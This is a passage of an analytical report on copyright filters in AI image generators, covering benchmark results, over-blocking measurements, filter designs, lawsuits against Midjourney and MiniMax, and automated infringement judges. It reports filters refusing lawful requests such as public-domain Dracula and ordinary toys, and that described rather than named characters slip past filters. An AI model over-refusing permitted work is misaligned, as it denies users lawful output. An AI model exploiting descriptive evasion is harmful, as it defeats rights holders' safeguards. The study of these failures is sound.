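He and colleagues asked whether a picture is so similar to an existing copyrighted character that people would recognise it, because such similarity makes infringement more likely in many countries. They didn't try to measure infringement itself. They considered a universal numerical definition infeasible because courts decide case by case and weigh several factors.

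Recognisability works reasonably well as a substitute for the legal test when a famous character appears in its current form. In other cases it can flag images that are free to use or miss ones that infringe. Most people would recognise the 1928 Mickey Mouse, who is free to use in the United States, while a near-copy of an unknown artist's drawing may infringe even though no evaluator recognises it. The list of 50 includes Snow White and Cinderella, whose fairy-tale versions belong to nobody. Recognisability also leaves out the step in which a court removes stock elements before comparing two works. It resembles the survey evidence that Judge Newman discounted in the Superman case.

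The judge was GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that interprets images. It matched the majority vote of six of the study's authors on 82.5% of 200 pictures. Its accuracy fell to 69% when the question named the character, perhaps because a name makes the question leading.

The judge's errors matter most for the lowest scores. If it wrongly flagged one clean picture in ten, 50 clean pictures would produce five detections, more than the 4.3 at the bottom of the table. The order of the countermeasures is more reliable than the 4.3 itself, because the gaps between 30, 14 and 4 are large.

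### Fourteen models in March 2026

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, July 2026) reports a much larger test, covering eleven commercial services and three models with downloadable weights. The researchers work for Sony AI and other parts of Sony, which owns film and game characters and so has an interest in how well other companies' filters work. The 201 entities tested were celebrities, company logos and three kinds of fictional character. A third of the 1,809 prompts named the entity, and the rest described its appearance without the name.

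A prompt counted as refused if the service returned an error indicating content moderation. Another model, Qwen3-VL, judged whether the remaining pictures contained anything recognisable. Both rates are shares of all prompts, including refused ones.

A prompt that describes a character without naming it can still produce a recognisable image, and filters block such prompts much less often than those with names. On average, about 50% of the prompts that named a character produced a recognisable image, compared with 27–28% of those that only described one. The services refused 7–8% of the descriptions. They refused 12% of all prompts, so they must have refused a little over 20% of those with names.

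The category made a large difference. These are averages over all 14 models for descriptions of about 60 words:

| Category | Refused | Recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| Superheroes and villains | 15% | 48% |
| Other comic, cartoon and manga characters | 9% | 27% |
| Video-game characters | 8% | 28% |
| Company logos | 2% | 31% |
| Celebrities | 6% | 8% |

Celebrities may score low because the descriptions of them were fairly generic, or because developers had removed famous faces from the training data. Descriptions of superheroes usually include a costume, which is easier to put into words than a face.

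The next table compares nine of the models.

| Model | All prompts: refused | All prompts: recognisable | Superheroes described in about 60 words: refused | Superheroes described in about 60 words: recognisable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% | 66% | 17% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% | 40% | 14% |
| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% | 18% | 43% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% | 37% | 29% |
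| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% | 22% | 39% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% | 12% | 52% |
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 6% | 44% | 8% | 58% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 (Stability AI) | 1% | 41% | 0% | 56% |
| FLUX.1-dev (downloadable) | 0% | 34% | 0% | 59% |

The first three models refused about 80% of the prompts with names. Most of the named prompts they accepted were for logos, and they refused named characters and celebrities almost every time. But Gen-4 Image produced a recognisable superhero for 43% of the long descriptions. Its filter seems to depend largely on names, so in practice the forbidden concept is the character's name. Amazon's Titan refused two-thirds of the described superheroes, which suggests that it also checks the description or the picture. An outsider can't tell which, because the error message doesn't include the reason for the refusal.

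DALL·E 3 refused 11% of all prompts but produced a recognisable character for only 18%. Prompt rewriting may explain the gap, because a rewritten prompt doesn't count as a refusal. A developer who compared services by refusal rate alone would miss the effect of rewriting.

The filters refused prompts for better-known entities only 1.2 times as often as prompts for less-known ones, although the better-known ones appeared recognisably in images 1.7 times as often. The second figure may be too high, since the judge also recognises famous characters more easily. The less-known entities weren't truly obscure, because a language model had supplied them.

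The judge is the weakest part of the evaluation. On 14,809 hand-labelled pictures, it was right 67.7% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 53.5% of the time. It tended to flag too many pictures. Some of its apparent errors may have been correct, because the human labels recorded whether a picture showed the intended entity, while the judge checked for any protected entity. The occurrence rates are therefore approximate, though the gap between 14% for Nova Canvas and 45% for Nano Banana is probably too wide for the judge's errors to explain.

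Hoag and colleagues leave "the boundary between recognizable IP and otherwise" to future work, but their instructions to the judge set a working boundary. The judge must count partial, stylised and altered depictions, but answer no if the picture is too generic to identify a single character. The test therefore depends on whether the judge can name a character, and the instructions don't specify which features have to be present.

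Newer models have the same problem. Фильм Про's *Midjourney возглавила антирейтинг нейросетей по нарушению авторских прав голливудских студий*, a Russian report from October 2026, describes tests of 15 models by VN.ai, a startup that checks generative AI for infringement. Every model produced a protected character at least once from a prompt that didn't name the character. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 improved markedly after Hollywood studios demanded that the company stop. The finding requires only one failure per model, and VN.ai's business depends on demand for such checks, but the result agrees with Sony's.

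### Lawful requests that filters refuse

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) provide the main measurement of over-blocking in *OVERT*. They used language models to write 4,600 prompts that sound risky but break no rule, and to rewrite a sample of 1,800 as unsafe prompts. They tested five systems, all now old, on the sample and the 1,785 resulting unsafe prompts. They tested DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT by hand, on about half of each set. The table gives the results for their copyright category, which covers many kinds of protected material as well as characters. The last column shows how often at least two of three vision models judged the picture from a permitted prompt to be harmful.

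| System | Permitted prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused | Permitted prompts with a picture judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 in ChatGPT | 47.0% | 72.0% | 2.0% |
| Imagen 3 | 9.5% | 14.5% | 21.0% |
| DALL·E 3 for developers | 5.5% | 34.5% | 16.5% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro | 3.0% | 11.5% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.5% | 0.0% | 22.0% |

ChatGPT refused nearly half of the permitted prompts, while the same image model refused 5.5% of them when used through OpenAI's developer interface. Cheng and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT used the same filters with stricter settings for the general public. A similar difference might help explain why Google's consumer tools were refusing Disney characters while Hoag and colleagues got so many recognisable pictures from Nano Banana through Google's cloud service.

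The last column suggests that refusing a permitted prompt may not always be a mistake. In four of the five systems, the copyright category had more pictures judged harmful than any other category of permitted prompts. Cheng and colleagues treat educational use of copyrighted material as fair, so a prompt for a classroom poster can count as permitted even if the resulting picture closely copies a protected work. Refusing that prompt would count as a mistake even though the picture would be judged harmful. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that some providers may want a stricter rule, and they show how to generate test prompts for one, such as a rule that allows only works by dead authors. That rule, like OpenAI's rule on living artists, doesn't match copyright law.

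Neither *OVERT* nor the Sony evaluation measures refusals of parody. Recognisability is a poor test for parody, because a parody has to remind people of its target. DETECT would count every successful parody of a listed character as a failure of the filter.

The evidence on public-domain figures consists of individual reports. About a week after OpenAI launched Sora 2 in autumn 2025, 404 Media's *People Are Crashing Out Over Sora 2’s New Guardrails* reported that the service blocked prompts for Steamboat Willie, Winnie the Pooh and Dracula in Paris, citing "similarity to third-party content". Dracula comes from an 1897 novel, and although some film versions are still under copyright, the user hadn't requested one. Meanwhile, the film industry thought the same filters were too weak. TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI* reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman had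 warned that some videos would get through, and that the Motion Picture Association had called for "immediate and decisive action".

Filters may also block generic figures, although the reason for a refusal is often unclear. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *Sora 2 Pro Moderation Block*, GunnarAndRiby complained that Sora had blocked a request involving a teddy bear and a toy rabbit. Another user guessed that the toys might be copyrighted, quoting OpenAI's rule that "Copyrighted characters and copyrighted music will be rejected." The guess could easily be wrong, because the same rules also exclude real people and uploaded pictures with human faces. The quoted rule also uses a legal category without specifying which characters belong to it.

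Most of an accurate filter's refusals can still be mistaken if few users ask for protected characters. He and colleagues tested a detector that asks a language model whether a prompt resembles any copyrighted character. It caught 93.7% of 200 descriptions of characters and wrongly flagged 3.3% of 200 ordinary prompts. At those rates, if 10 of every 1,000 requests sought a protected character, the detector would correctly flag about 9 of them and wrongly flag about 33 of the other 990, so nearly four in five of its flags would be wrong. The error rate is probably higher than 3.3% for requests for unprotected cartoon mice and plumbers, because He and colleagues chose ordinary prompts that were unlikely to raise copyright issues.

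Rewriting prompts avoids refusals but can change a lawful request without the user being told. When Cheng and colleagues had people check whether rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, 66% of prompts about sexual content and 44% of prompts about illegal activities did. They did not repeat this check for copyright, and CONS can't replace it. If a user asks for the 1928 Mickey, which the law allows, and gets an unrelated cartoon mouse, the picture can still get a high CONS score.

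### A written policy for five characters

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *InGuard*, come closer to a boundary specification. Their filter, built at the Chinese company Alibaba, controls Snow White, Doraemon, the Minions, Elsa and SpongeBob SquarePants. Their written policy also lists what doesn't count:

- associated characters, such as SpongeBob's friend Patrick Star
- characters outside the list, such as Batman and Pikachu
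- lookalikes that share visual features with a controlled character
- generic mythological and public-domain figures

A picture counts as showing the character only if it matches the classic version almost as closely as a portrait would. It doesn't count if the headwear is missing, the hairstyle is wrong, or the figure is blurred or partly hidden.

Under a rule like this, the clean-shaven man in Mario's cap and overalls would pass. Hoag and colleagues' judge might well flag him, since it is instructed to count partial and altered depictions. The two evaluation policies differ in the same way the two engineers did, and a model could do well under one and badly under the other with the same pictures.

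The Alibaba policy is easier to apply consistently, but it isn't a legal boundary. The list of five is a product decision, since Disney owns Elsa's sister Anna as well as Elsa. The strict visual standard probably reduces false alarms but also lets close imitations through, and no court has held that leaving off a hat is enough to avoid infringement.

*InGuard* works in three stages and defines the character in more than one way. It first classifies the prompt and, if the prompt refers to a controlled character, alters the prompt's numerical code to remove what it shares with the character's English and Chinese names. Partway through generation, a classifier trained on labelled pictures checks the unfinished image. Wang and colleagues compared *InGuard* with a conventional pair of filters on prompts where both the request and the unfiltered picture were harmless. The conventional filters blocked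 9.3–10.6% of these requests, depending on the image model, while *InGuard* blocked or altered 2.6–4.5%. These rates include mistakes by the filters for sexual and gory content, so they don't measure the character filter's errors alone.

They also leave out lawful requests for a public-domain character who shares a name with a protected one. Prompts that named Snow White produced the controlled character in only 37–66% of cases, depending on the image model, compared with 83–94% for Doraemon. Some of the other pictures may be poor drawings of Disney's heroine, but others may show a different Snow White, such as the Grimms', whom anyone may draw. The policy exempts public-domain figures, yet it classifies a prompt that names Snow White as a request for the controlled character. If the filter changes a picture of the Grimms' Snow White, the change doesn't count as a mistake, because Wang and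 colleagues measure mistakes only on prompts that the policy classifies as safe.

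## Ultraman, Midjourney and MiniMax: image generators in court

In 2024, a Chinese court ordered a company to filter its image generator in a case about the superhero Ultraman. American film studios want a similar order against Midjourney, which generated an image of Indiana Jones from a prompt about an unnamed archaeologist.

### The order in Guangzhou

Ultraman is a silver and red giant from a Japanese television franchise that began in 1966. The name covers a family of heroes, such as Ultraman Tiga, who share a general design. The franchise's exclusive licensee in China sued the operator of a website with a chatbot and an image generator. Users could get pictures of Ultraman by typing a prompt that contained his name (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026, in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*). The Guangzhou Internet Court (2024) ruled for the licensee on 8 February 2024. The decision may be the first anywhere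 to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement.

The court found pictures that were substantially similar to one or more versions of Ultraman. This approach helps a copyright owner more than the Ninth Circuit's approach to Eleanor, which counted only the traits all eleven cars shared, because a picture that matches one version of Ultraman infringes even if the other versions look quite different.

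According to Linklaters' *China*, the claim covered both reproduction (copying a work) and adaptation (making a new version of it), and the court found both. It applied adaptation to pictures that kept part of Ultraman's original expression and added new features. The ruling covers partial likenesses, but the court didn't specify how much of the original expression has to remain, and people in this case had asked for Ultraman.

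The licensee had also asked the court to order Ultraman removed from the training data and to award 300,000 yuan, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. The court awarded 10,000 yuan, about $1,400. It did not order the removal because the defendant used another company's model and hadn't trained it. Many services work this way. They can't use concept erasure because they can't change the model's parameters, so they can only filter inputs and outputs.

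### Testing compliance

The court required keyword filtering and similar measures effective enough that normal use of Ultraman-related prompts could not produce images substantially similar to the works in the case.

This has the same structure as the formal condition for erasure in the first section, which set a tolerance $\delta$ for undesired images over a class of target prompts. Here the target prompts are normal ones related to Ultraman, the undesired images are the substantially similar ones, and $\delta$ is apparently zero. An engineer could write a few hundred such prompts, generate several pictures from each and have reviewers check them. Suppose that all $n$ pictures pass, and treat each as an independent trial. The true failure rate $r$ is then, with 95% confidence, no more than

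$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If none of 1,000 test pictures infringes, the test therefore shows that $r$ is below about 0.3%. A site that received a million such requests could still produce up to 3,000 infringing pictures, so a test of this kind can show that failures are rare but can't prove that users "cannot" get an infringing picture.

Choosing the prompts is harder than the arithmetic. "Tiga" is surely related to Ultraman, although a filter for the word "Ultraman" would miss it. A prompt for a silver giant with glowing eyes who fights monsters in Tokyo is less clear, because it describes Ultraman without naming him. Such descriptions often get past filters, as the tests in the previous section showed. The word "normal" presumably excludes people who set out to defeat the filter, but a child who has forgotten the hero's name might type the same description. Reviewers would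 also have to judge substantial similarity themselves. An engineer could use the order to detect clear failures but couldn't certify that the service complies.

The order has no preserve set either, so a site that refused every request for a superhero would comply. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Awaken the Warrior of Light* (2024) reads the judgment as an effort not to overregulate AI providers, but that restraint limits the burden on the company without helping a user who wants an original silver giant.

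### Users who train their own Ultraman

The defendant in Hangzhou let its users teach a model new characters. They uploaded pictures and trained a LoRA (short for low-rank adaptation), a small add-on that changes what an image model draws. If $W$ is one of the model's matrices, the add-on replaces it with

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are thin matrices with far fewer numbers than $W$. Many erasure methods also work by adding a change to $W$. Here the change puts a character in, so a platform that had erased Ultraman from its base model might find him back within the hour.

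The platform displayed Ultraman material on its home page and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works", according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*. In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held it liable for contributory infringement, which means helping or encouraging others to infringe. The court ordered it to stop and to pay 30,000 yuan, a tenth of what the licensee had sought. Hogan Lovells notes that the court rejected a separate unfair competition claim and that the licensee appealed. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld the result on 30 December. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), it reasoned that the platform should have known what its users were training and had failed to take effective preventive measures.

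A Shanghai court cleared a platform in November 2025 on similar facts. A user had trained a LoRA on Medusa, a character from the series *Fights Break Sphere*. The court held the user liable for reproducing the character's original expression but found no fault in the platform, which had a complaint procedure and copyright terms in its user agreement. The two platforms differed in their knowledge and precautions, and neither result depended on which of the character's attributes the pictures kept. A platform can document its precautions much more easily than it can define which attributes make up a protected character.

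### Twenty-nine prompts for Midjourney

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in Los Angeles in June 2025. Warner Bros. followed in September, and the court later consolidated the cases. No court has yet decided whether the studios' allegations are true.

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) describes most groups of characters as having "conceptual and physical qualities" that make them distinctive and recognisable, which closely follows the Towle test. It then briefly describes the characters. Shrek, for example, is a large, bald, dull-green ogre with trumpet-shaped ears, and Lightning McQueen is a red race car with a yellow lightning bolt and the number 95.

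The owners wrote these descriptions, but they vary a lot in how well they would work as boundary specifications. McQueen's would exclude nearly every other red car. Elsa's lists power over ice and snow, a glittering blue dress and flowing light blond hair, and it also fits many of the stock ice princesses that Lee and colleagues generated. The Boss Baby usually wears "a full suit, or just a diaper", and the diaper wouldn't distinguish him from most babies. The studios don't need more precise descriptions, because they put Midjourney's pictures next to their own.

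The main list of examples begins with 29 prompts, which fall into four groups:

| What the prompt names | Prompts | Example | Character in the picture, according to the studios |
|---|---|---|---|
| A character | 24 | "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" | Yoda |
| A film or series | 3 | "How to Train Your Dragon" | Toothless and Hiccup |
| A studio | 1 | "Pixar" | Sulley, from *Monsters, Inc.* |
| None of these | 1 | "Superhero fight scene" | Spider-Man |

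Ten of the 29 prompts also specify a screenshot or film still, which invites the closest possible copy. Lawyers had good reason to choose such prompts, but the list is a poor guide to borderline pictures because in all 29 cases they are asking the court to recognise a famous character in more or less its usual form.

### The safeguards the studios want

The studios allege that Midjourney could "easily" prevent this by rejecting prompts that request their characters or by screening finished images. They point out that Midjourney already blocks violence and nudity and that other AI services have copyright protections.

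Their own examples show how much the image screen would have to catch. A list of characters' names would stop 24 of the prompts, and adding titles would stop three more. Blocking the word "Pixar" would also block people who only want the studio's general look. No sensible list would include "superhero fight scene", so only a check on the picture could catch the Spider-Man which that prompt produced.

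The comparison with nudity is partly persuasive, because it shows that Midjourney has somewhere to put a filter. But filtering nudity doesn't require knowing who owns any rights or when they expire. In *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, the lawyer Yelena Ambartsumian told Bloomberg Law that "figuring out whether an output is infringement is not so simple". She also thought that Midjourney didn't want such controls because its users like recognisable characters. Both points can be true, because an image of Yoda is easy to judge even if one of a man in a tuxedo is not.

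According to Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown*, the studios want an order restricting Midjourney's ability to generate their characters "without appropriate safeguards". A US court would have to be more precise, since federal rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires. The judge would have to either write part of a boundary specification or adopt one from the parties. The result can be far too broad, as in the 1940 injunction that barred imitation of any of Superman's feats of strength.

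### Midjourney's defences

In its August 2025 answer, Midjourney argued that training is fair use because its model learns patterns and techniques as an artist does and makes pictures from scratch. Bloomberg Law's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) reported that Midjourney also argued that it can't police tens of millions of users, including the studios, and relies on copyright owners to notify it.

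Midjourney said the studios could have sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which shields platforms from liability for what users post if the platforms remove infringing material on request. Lawyers disagree about whether this protection covers a company whose own software generates the pictures. Notices would also be awkward in practice, because each one identifies a picture that already exists, and the same prompt can produce a slightly different one a minute later. To block new pictures of Yoda, Midjourney would need a way to generalise from the reported one, which is the same problem a filter has to solve.

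Another lawyer, Randall McCarthy, argued that a generated picture may be only a draft, because users can alter it afterwards. This is a fair objection to treating every output as a finished infringement, but it is weaker where the service itself displays the picture, as the studios allege Midjourney does on its public "Explore" page.

### How many prompts did the lawyers try?

Midjourney asked to see every prompt that the studios' lawyers had tried, including those left out of the complaint, but the court refused on 15 June 2026. Tushnet (2026), in *Midjourney can’t force Disney to disclose the prompts it used*, explains that the court treated the unused prompts as lawyers' preparation for a lawsuit, which opponents can almost never obtain. Midjourney can still search its own records for the prompts.

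Midjourney's request is understandable. If the lawyers got their 29 successes from 30 prompts, the model produces infringing pictures much more easily than if they needed 3,000. Tushnet, a law professor, criticises the ruling for making this harder to find out. The court thought the missing prompts were trivial beside the tens of millions of subscribers' prompts associated with the studios' works, which the parties planned to sample.

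A random sample of real requests would be much better evidence than either side's hand-picked examples, but reviewers would have to label it. Suppose they look at 1,000 pictures and call 300 infringing. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is between about 27% and 33%. If the reviewers disagree about another 100 pictures, the estimate ranges from 30% to 40% depending on which reviewers one believes. Only a clearer definition of the character can narrow that range, because a larger sample reduces only the sampling error.

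The June ruling also granted a small part of Midjourney's request for information about the studios' own use of AI. The studios must produce documents that show plans for, or approval of, AI-generated images and videos for consumers that feature the works in the case, but they don't have to disclose information about their internal tools. Midjourney asked a judge to reconsider these limits, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

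The studios will learn far more about Midjourney. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) reports that a court order of 29 September requires Midjourney to hand over all the images and videos used to train its video model and versions 4 to 8 of its image model, with their captions. The captions could be the most useful part, since they would show which images were paired with the word "Yoda" in training, and whether any pictures of Spider-Man were captioned only as "superhero".

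### The motion after Cox

The US Supreme Court's March 2026 decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* limited internet providers' liability for their customers' infringement. Midjourney relied on the decision in July when it asked the court hearing the studios' case to reject their contributory infringement claim. According to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026), Midjourney argued that a service isn't liable merely because some users exploit it, and that the studios hadn't alleged any affirmative encouragement. OpenAI had already succeeded with the same strategy in its own litigation, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court’s decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026).

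The studios replied in August that their complaints are "replete with allegations" of Midjourney's intent, and that the motion fails to address vicarious liability, which can apply to a company that profits from infringement it has the power to stop (summarised in MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026)). Judge Kronstadt had not ruled by mid-October, when PayAuthors last reported on the motion.

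A win for Midjourney would leave the claim of direct infringement in place, and that claim depends on who makes the picture. A service that makes the pictures is responsible for each infringing one, but if users make them, a service that merely knows about the infringement may have little legal reason to filter after *Cox*. The lawyer Robert Rosenberg summarized the studios' side to Bloomberg Law: "YouTube didn't create the work. Midjourney created the work." The Guangzhou court took the same view of its defendant, while the Hangzhou courts treated the users as the infringers and the platform as their helper.

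### MiniMax and the "near perfect likenesses"

The three studios also sued MiniMax, a Chinese company whose Hailuo AI service makes images and short videos. MiniMax moved to dismiss the case, arguing in part that the studios hadn't shown valid copyrights in the characters apart from the films. Judge Stanley Blumenfeld Jr. denied the motion on 22 May 2026.

At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support the claim. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) explains that Judge Blumenfeld cited the Batmobile decision for the rule that copyright covers "sufficiently distinctive" characters, and held that the complaint identified dozens of them. So many could pass at once because nobody seriously doubts that a character like Darth Vader is distinctive. Eleanor's owner, by contrast, had litigated for years over one car.

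The outputs were just as easy to assess. Blumenfeld found that samples made by the studios' lawyers plausibly established that the service "readily produces infringing images when prompted". His order reproduces one that shows the *Star Wars* robots R2-D2 and C-3PO (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Blumenfeld Jr. rejects motions to dismiss*, 2026). The studios had described the outputs as "near perfect likenesses". He would have had to say which parts of a character matter for infringement if the image had shown a robot with R2-D2's dome and a different body.

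The contributory infringement claim survived because of how MiniMax allegedly advertised Hailuo. The company marketed it as a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and allegedly used the studios' characters to promote it. According to Offit Kurman, MiniMax also sponsored tutorials on how to make, for example, "Spider-Man and Supergirl kissing in the park". Midjourney says such encouragement is missing from its own case.

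The studios allege that Hailuo's pictures often contain costumes, accessories and background details that the prompt didn't specify. A developer could build a filter that lists the attributes that appear in a picture but not in its prompt, and checks whether they all belong to one character. The archaeologist prompt specified a whip and a fedora, so the pouch across his shoulder must have come from the model. Several such details together would be better evidence of copying than anything the user requested. The check doesn't work when the prompt names the character, because the name implies all of the character's attributes.

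### A man in a long coat

The same federal court in Los Angeles received a harder case about an image, this one involving the film *Blade Runner 2049*. When Elon Musk presented Tesla's Cybercab in October 2024, he showed, for 11 seconds, an AI-generated image of a man in a long coat facing a ruined city. Musk told the audience "I love Blade Runner" and praised the "duster he's wearing". The film's owner, Alcon, had just refused permission to use its imagery. Alcon alleges that Tesla or Musk then gave a still from the film to an image generator.

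Alcon listed 12 elements that the picture shares with the film, including the post-apocalyptic setting and a society that must decide whether humans and AI will live together. Musk's side replied that these are general ideas. That seems right for these two, and the second isn't visible in a still image. The argument that the picture copies the film is stronger if the figure, coat, pose, ruins and light are considered together, as Judge Newman's view of characters as combinations would suggest.

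Judge George Wu let the case go ahead in February 2026 without deciding whether the picture was substantially similar to the film, as Reason's *Judge Lets Blade Runner 2049 Copyright Suit Against Elon Musk and Tesla* (2026) reported. Wu noted only "general similarities", but Tesla had a high-resolution copy of the still and Musk controlled an AI image generator. Together, these made it plausible that somebody had copied the still to make the picture. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) explains that this copying could infringe copyright, whatever the picture looked like.

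No court in these American cases has yet ruled on whether an output that keeps only some of a work's attributes infringes. *Alcon* may not lead to such a ruling either, since Alcon could win just by proving that the still was copied. An output filter couldn't have helped Tesla with that claim, because the alleged infringement took place before there was any output to check.

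## Programs that apply copyright tests to images

A filter has to decide while the user waits whether a picture copies too much of a character, a question that can take courts years to settle. Several research groups have written programs that estimate whether one picture infringes the copyright in another, or that choose pictures less likely to infringe. The legal test behind these programs is substantial similarity, which US judges still require copyright owners to plausibly claim when they sue over AI outputs, as Whitford reported in *US judges stay true to ‘substantial similarity’ test in weighing AI output* (2026).

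### Abstraction, filtration and comparison

The legal method that suits a program best is the abstraction, filtration and comparison test, which the Second Circuit set out in 1992 in a dispute over computer programs. A court first describes the work at several levels, from its general purpose down to its details, much as Learned Hand did with plays. At each level it removes whatever copyright doesn't protect, such as ideas, stock elements and material in the public domain. Finally, it compares what is left with the defendant's work.

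For Mario, the first step might produce a list that runs from "a man who jumps" through "a plumber in a red cap and blue overalls" to the exact shape of his nose and moustache. The second step would certainly remove the jumping man. The court would find it harder to decide whether to remove the plumber's outfit, and that decision could affect the result of the third step.

Other American courts use other methods. The court in the Honda case, for example, compared overall impressions. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that the test for similarity can differ by circuit, so a programmer has to choose which court's test to implement.

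### From a weighted sum to a debate

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *RLCP*, imitated the Ninth Circuit's two-part test with two existing measures of similarity. One compares the CLIP codes of the two pictures, and the other compares them in a way designed to match human perception. RLCP adds the two scores with weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

$$CL = \alpha\, S_{\text{semantic}} + \beta\, S_{\text{perceptual}}.$$

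Adding the two scores is a poor model of this test, because a plaintiff has to satisfy both parts. With equal weights, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give the same total as two scores of 0.5. Taking the lower of the two scores would be closer to the law.

Three of the same researchers then helped to write a program that follows the steps of abstraction, filtration and comparison. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *CopyJudge*, gave each step to OpenAI's GPT-4o:

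1. The model describes the composition, themes, colours, textures and any unique elements of both pictures.

2. A second request asks which of these elements are "likely unprotectable under copyright law", such as generic concepts and common patterns, and which are original.

3. Three instances of the model each give a similarity score from 0 to 1, a confidence level and a reason. They see each other's answers and may change their own. The debate ends when the scores are close enough or after five rounds, and a further instance combines them into a final score.

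CopyJudge classifies a picture as infringing if the final score is above a threshold. The models also receive example pictures that human raters scored for similarity, three pictures for each score from 0 to 5.

Some of the model's reasons resemble a court's. It gave two muscular, green-skinned figures a score of 0.37 on the grounds that this look is a common trope and that their clothes and weapons differed. But in another case it gave a score of 0.9 partly because of "the iconic nature of the original artwork", although fame doesn't make a work more protected.

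CopyJudge takes about 89 seconds for each pair of pictures. A filter that used it to compare an output with one reference picture for each of 50 characters would need over an hour if it ran the comparisons one at a time. CopyJudge would therefore be better suited to reviewing doubtful pictures than to checking every output.

### How accurate CopyJudge is

Liu and colleagues used two test sets. The first came from D-Rep, a collection with 4,000 test pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. The second contained 120 generated pictures based on ten cartoon characters and ten artworks. For each character or artwork, they picked one infringing and one non-infringing picture from each of three image models.

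The table shows the share of correct answers. The first row, which is not from the paper, shows what a program would score if it never found infringement.

| Method | D-Rep | Cartoon characters | Artworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | about 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Pixel-by-pixel distance | 27.4% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| RLCP | 27.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| SSCD, a copy detector | 43.7% | 58.3% | 90.0% |
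| PDF-Emb, trained on 36,000 D-Rep pairs | 79.9% | 61.7% | 81.7% |
| CopyJudge | 75.7% | 91.7% | 93.3% |

On D-Rep, CopyJudge scores less than three points higher than a program that always answers "no" would. Its other published score for this test implies that it found a little under half of the infringing pairs, and that a little over half of the pairs it flagged were infringing.

CopyJudge did much better on the cartoon characters, with 55 correct answers out of 60. The published scores imply that all five errors were infringing pictures it missed, so it never flagged a non-infringing one. But the researchers hand-picked these pictures as examples of infringement and non-infringement, which probably left out most of the difficult ones. The test doesn't show how CopyJudge would classify the clean-shaven man in Mario's cap and overalls.

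Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of the program separately on 200 D-Rep pairs. GPT-4o alone was right in 73.7% of cases. Adding the three legal steps raised this to 76.5%, as did adding the examples with human scores instead. The examples also gave a better balance between missed infringements and false alarms. They therefore helped at least as much as the legal steps, although 200 pairs are too few to be sure.

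A model can also use CopyJudge's score and reasons to rewrite the prompt over several rounds, making the picture less similar each time. For cartoon characters drawn by Stable Diffusion, this lowered the average score from 0.81 to 0.45. However, CopyJudge supplied both the feedback and the final scores, so some of the improvement may come from prompts that fit its scoring errors.

### Who supplied the correct answers

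The D-Rep raters scored these pictures for similarity, and Liu and colleagues treated a score of 4 or more as infringement. No judge or lawyer labelled the pictures. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AMCR*, used the same collection but counted only scores above 4 as infringement, so a pair with a score of exactly 4 infringes only under Liu and colleagues' threshold.

Similarity ratings can also conflict with the law. In one case, the raters gave the highest score to two pictures of the same person. CopyJudge gave them a low score because the lighting, clothes, pose and composition differed, which counted as an error. But a photographer has no claim to the sitter's face, so CopyJudge's score may have been the better one legally.

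A more basic problem is that at least eight of the ten artworks, including the *Mona Lisa* and *The Birth of Venus*, are in the public domain. A program that applied the filtration step properly would find nothing to protect in the *Mona Lisa* and pass even an exact copy, which would count as an error in this test. The 93.3% therefore measures how well CopyJudge recognises close imitations, and only the cartoon results give much evidence of how it judges protected works.

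*Can Large Vision-Language Models Detect Images Copyright Infringement from GenAI?* (2025) acknowledges that its labels rest on common sense and consensus and don't fully account for legal thresholds. GPT-4o is now well out of date, and a current model might agree with such labels more often, but it would still be learning somebody's view of similarity.

### Returning the most ordinary picture

A different approach avoids comparing outputs with protected pictures at all. Chiba-Okabe and Su (2024), in *Tackling Copyright Issues in AI Image Generation Through Originality Estimation and Genericization*, generate several pictures for a prompt and return the most ordinary one. They call this genericization. It relies on a numerical definition of originality:

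$$\text{Originality}(c \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P(\cdot \mid x)}\big[d(c, y)\big].$$

Here $c$ is a picture, $x$ is a description such as "a mouse", and $P(\cdot \mid x)$ is the range of works people make to fit that description. $d$ measures the distance between two pictures. A picture is original in this sense if it is far from the average work of its kind. Mickey Mouse scores high because he differs a lot from ordinary drawings of mice.

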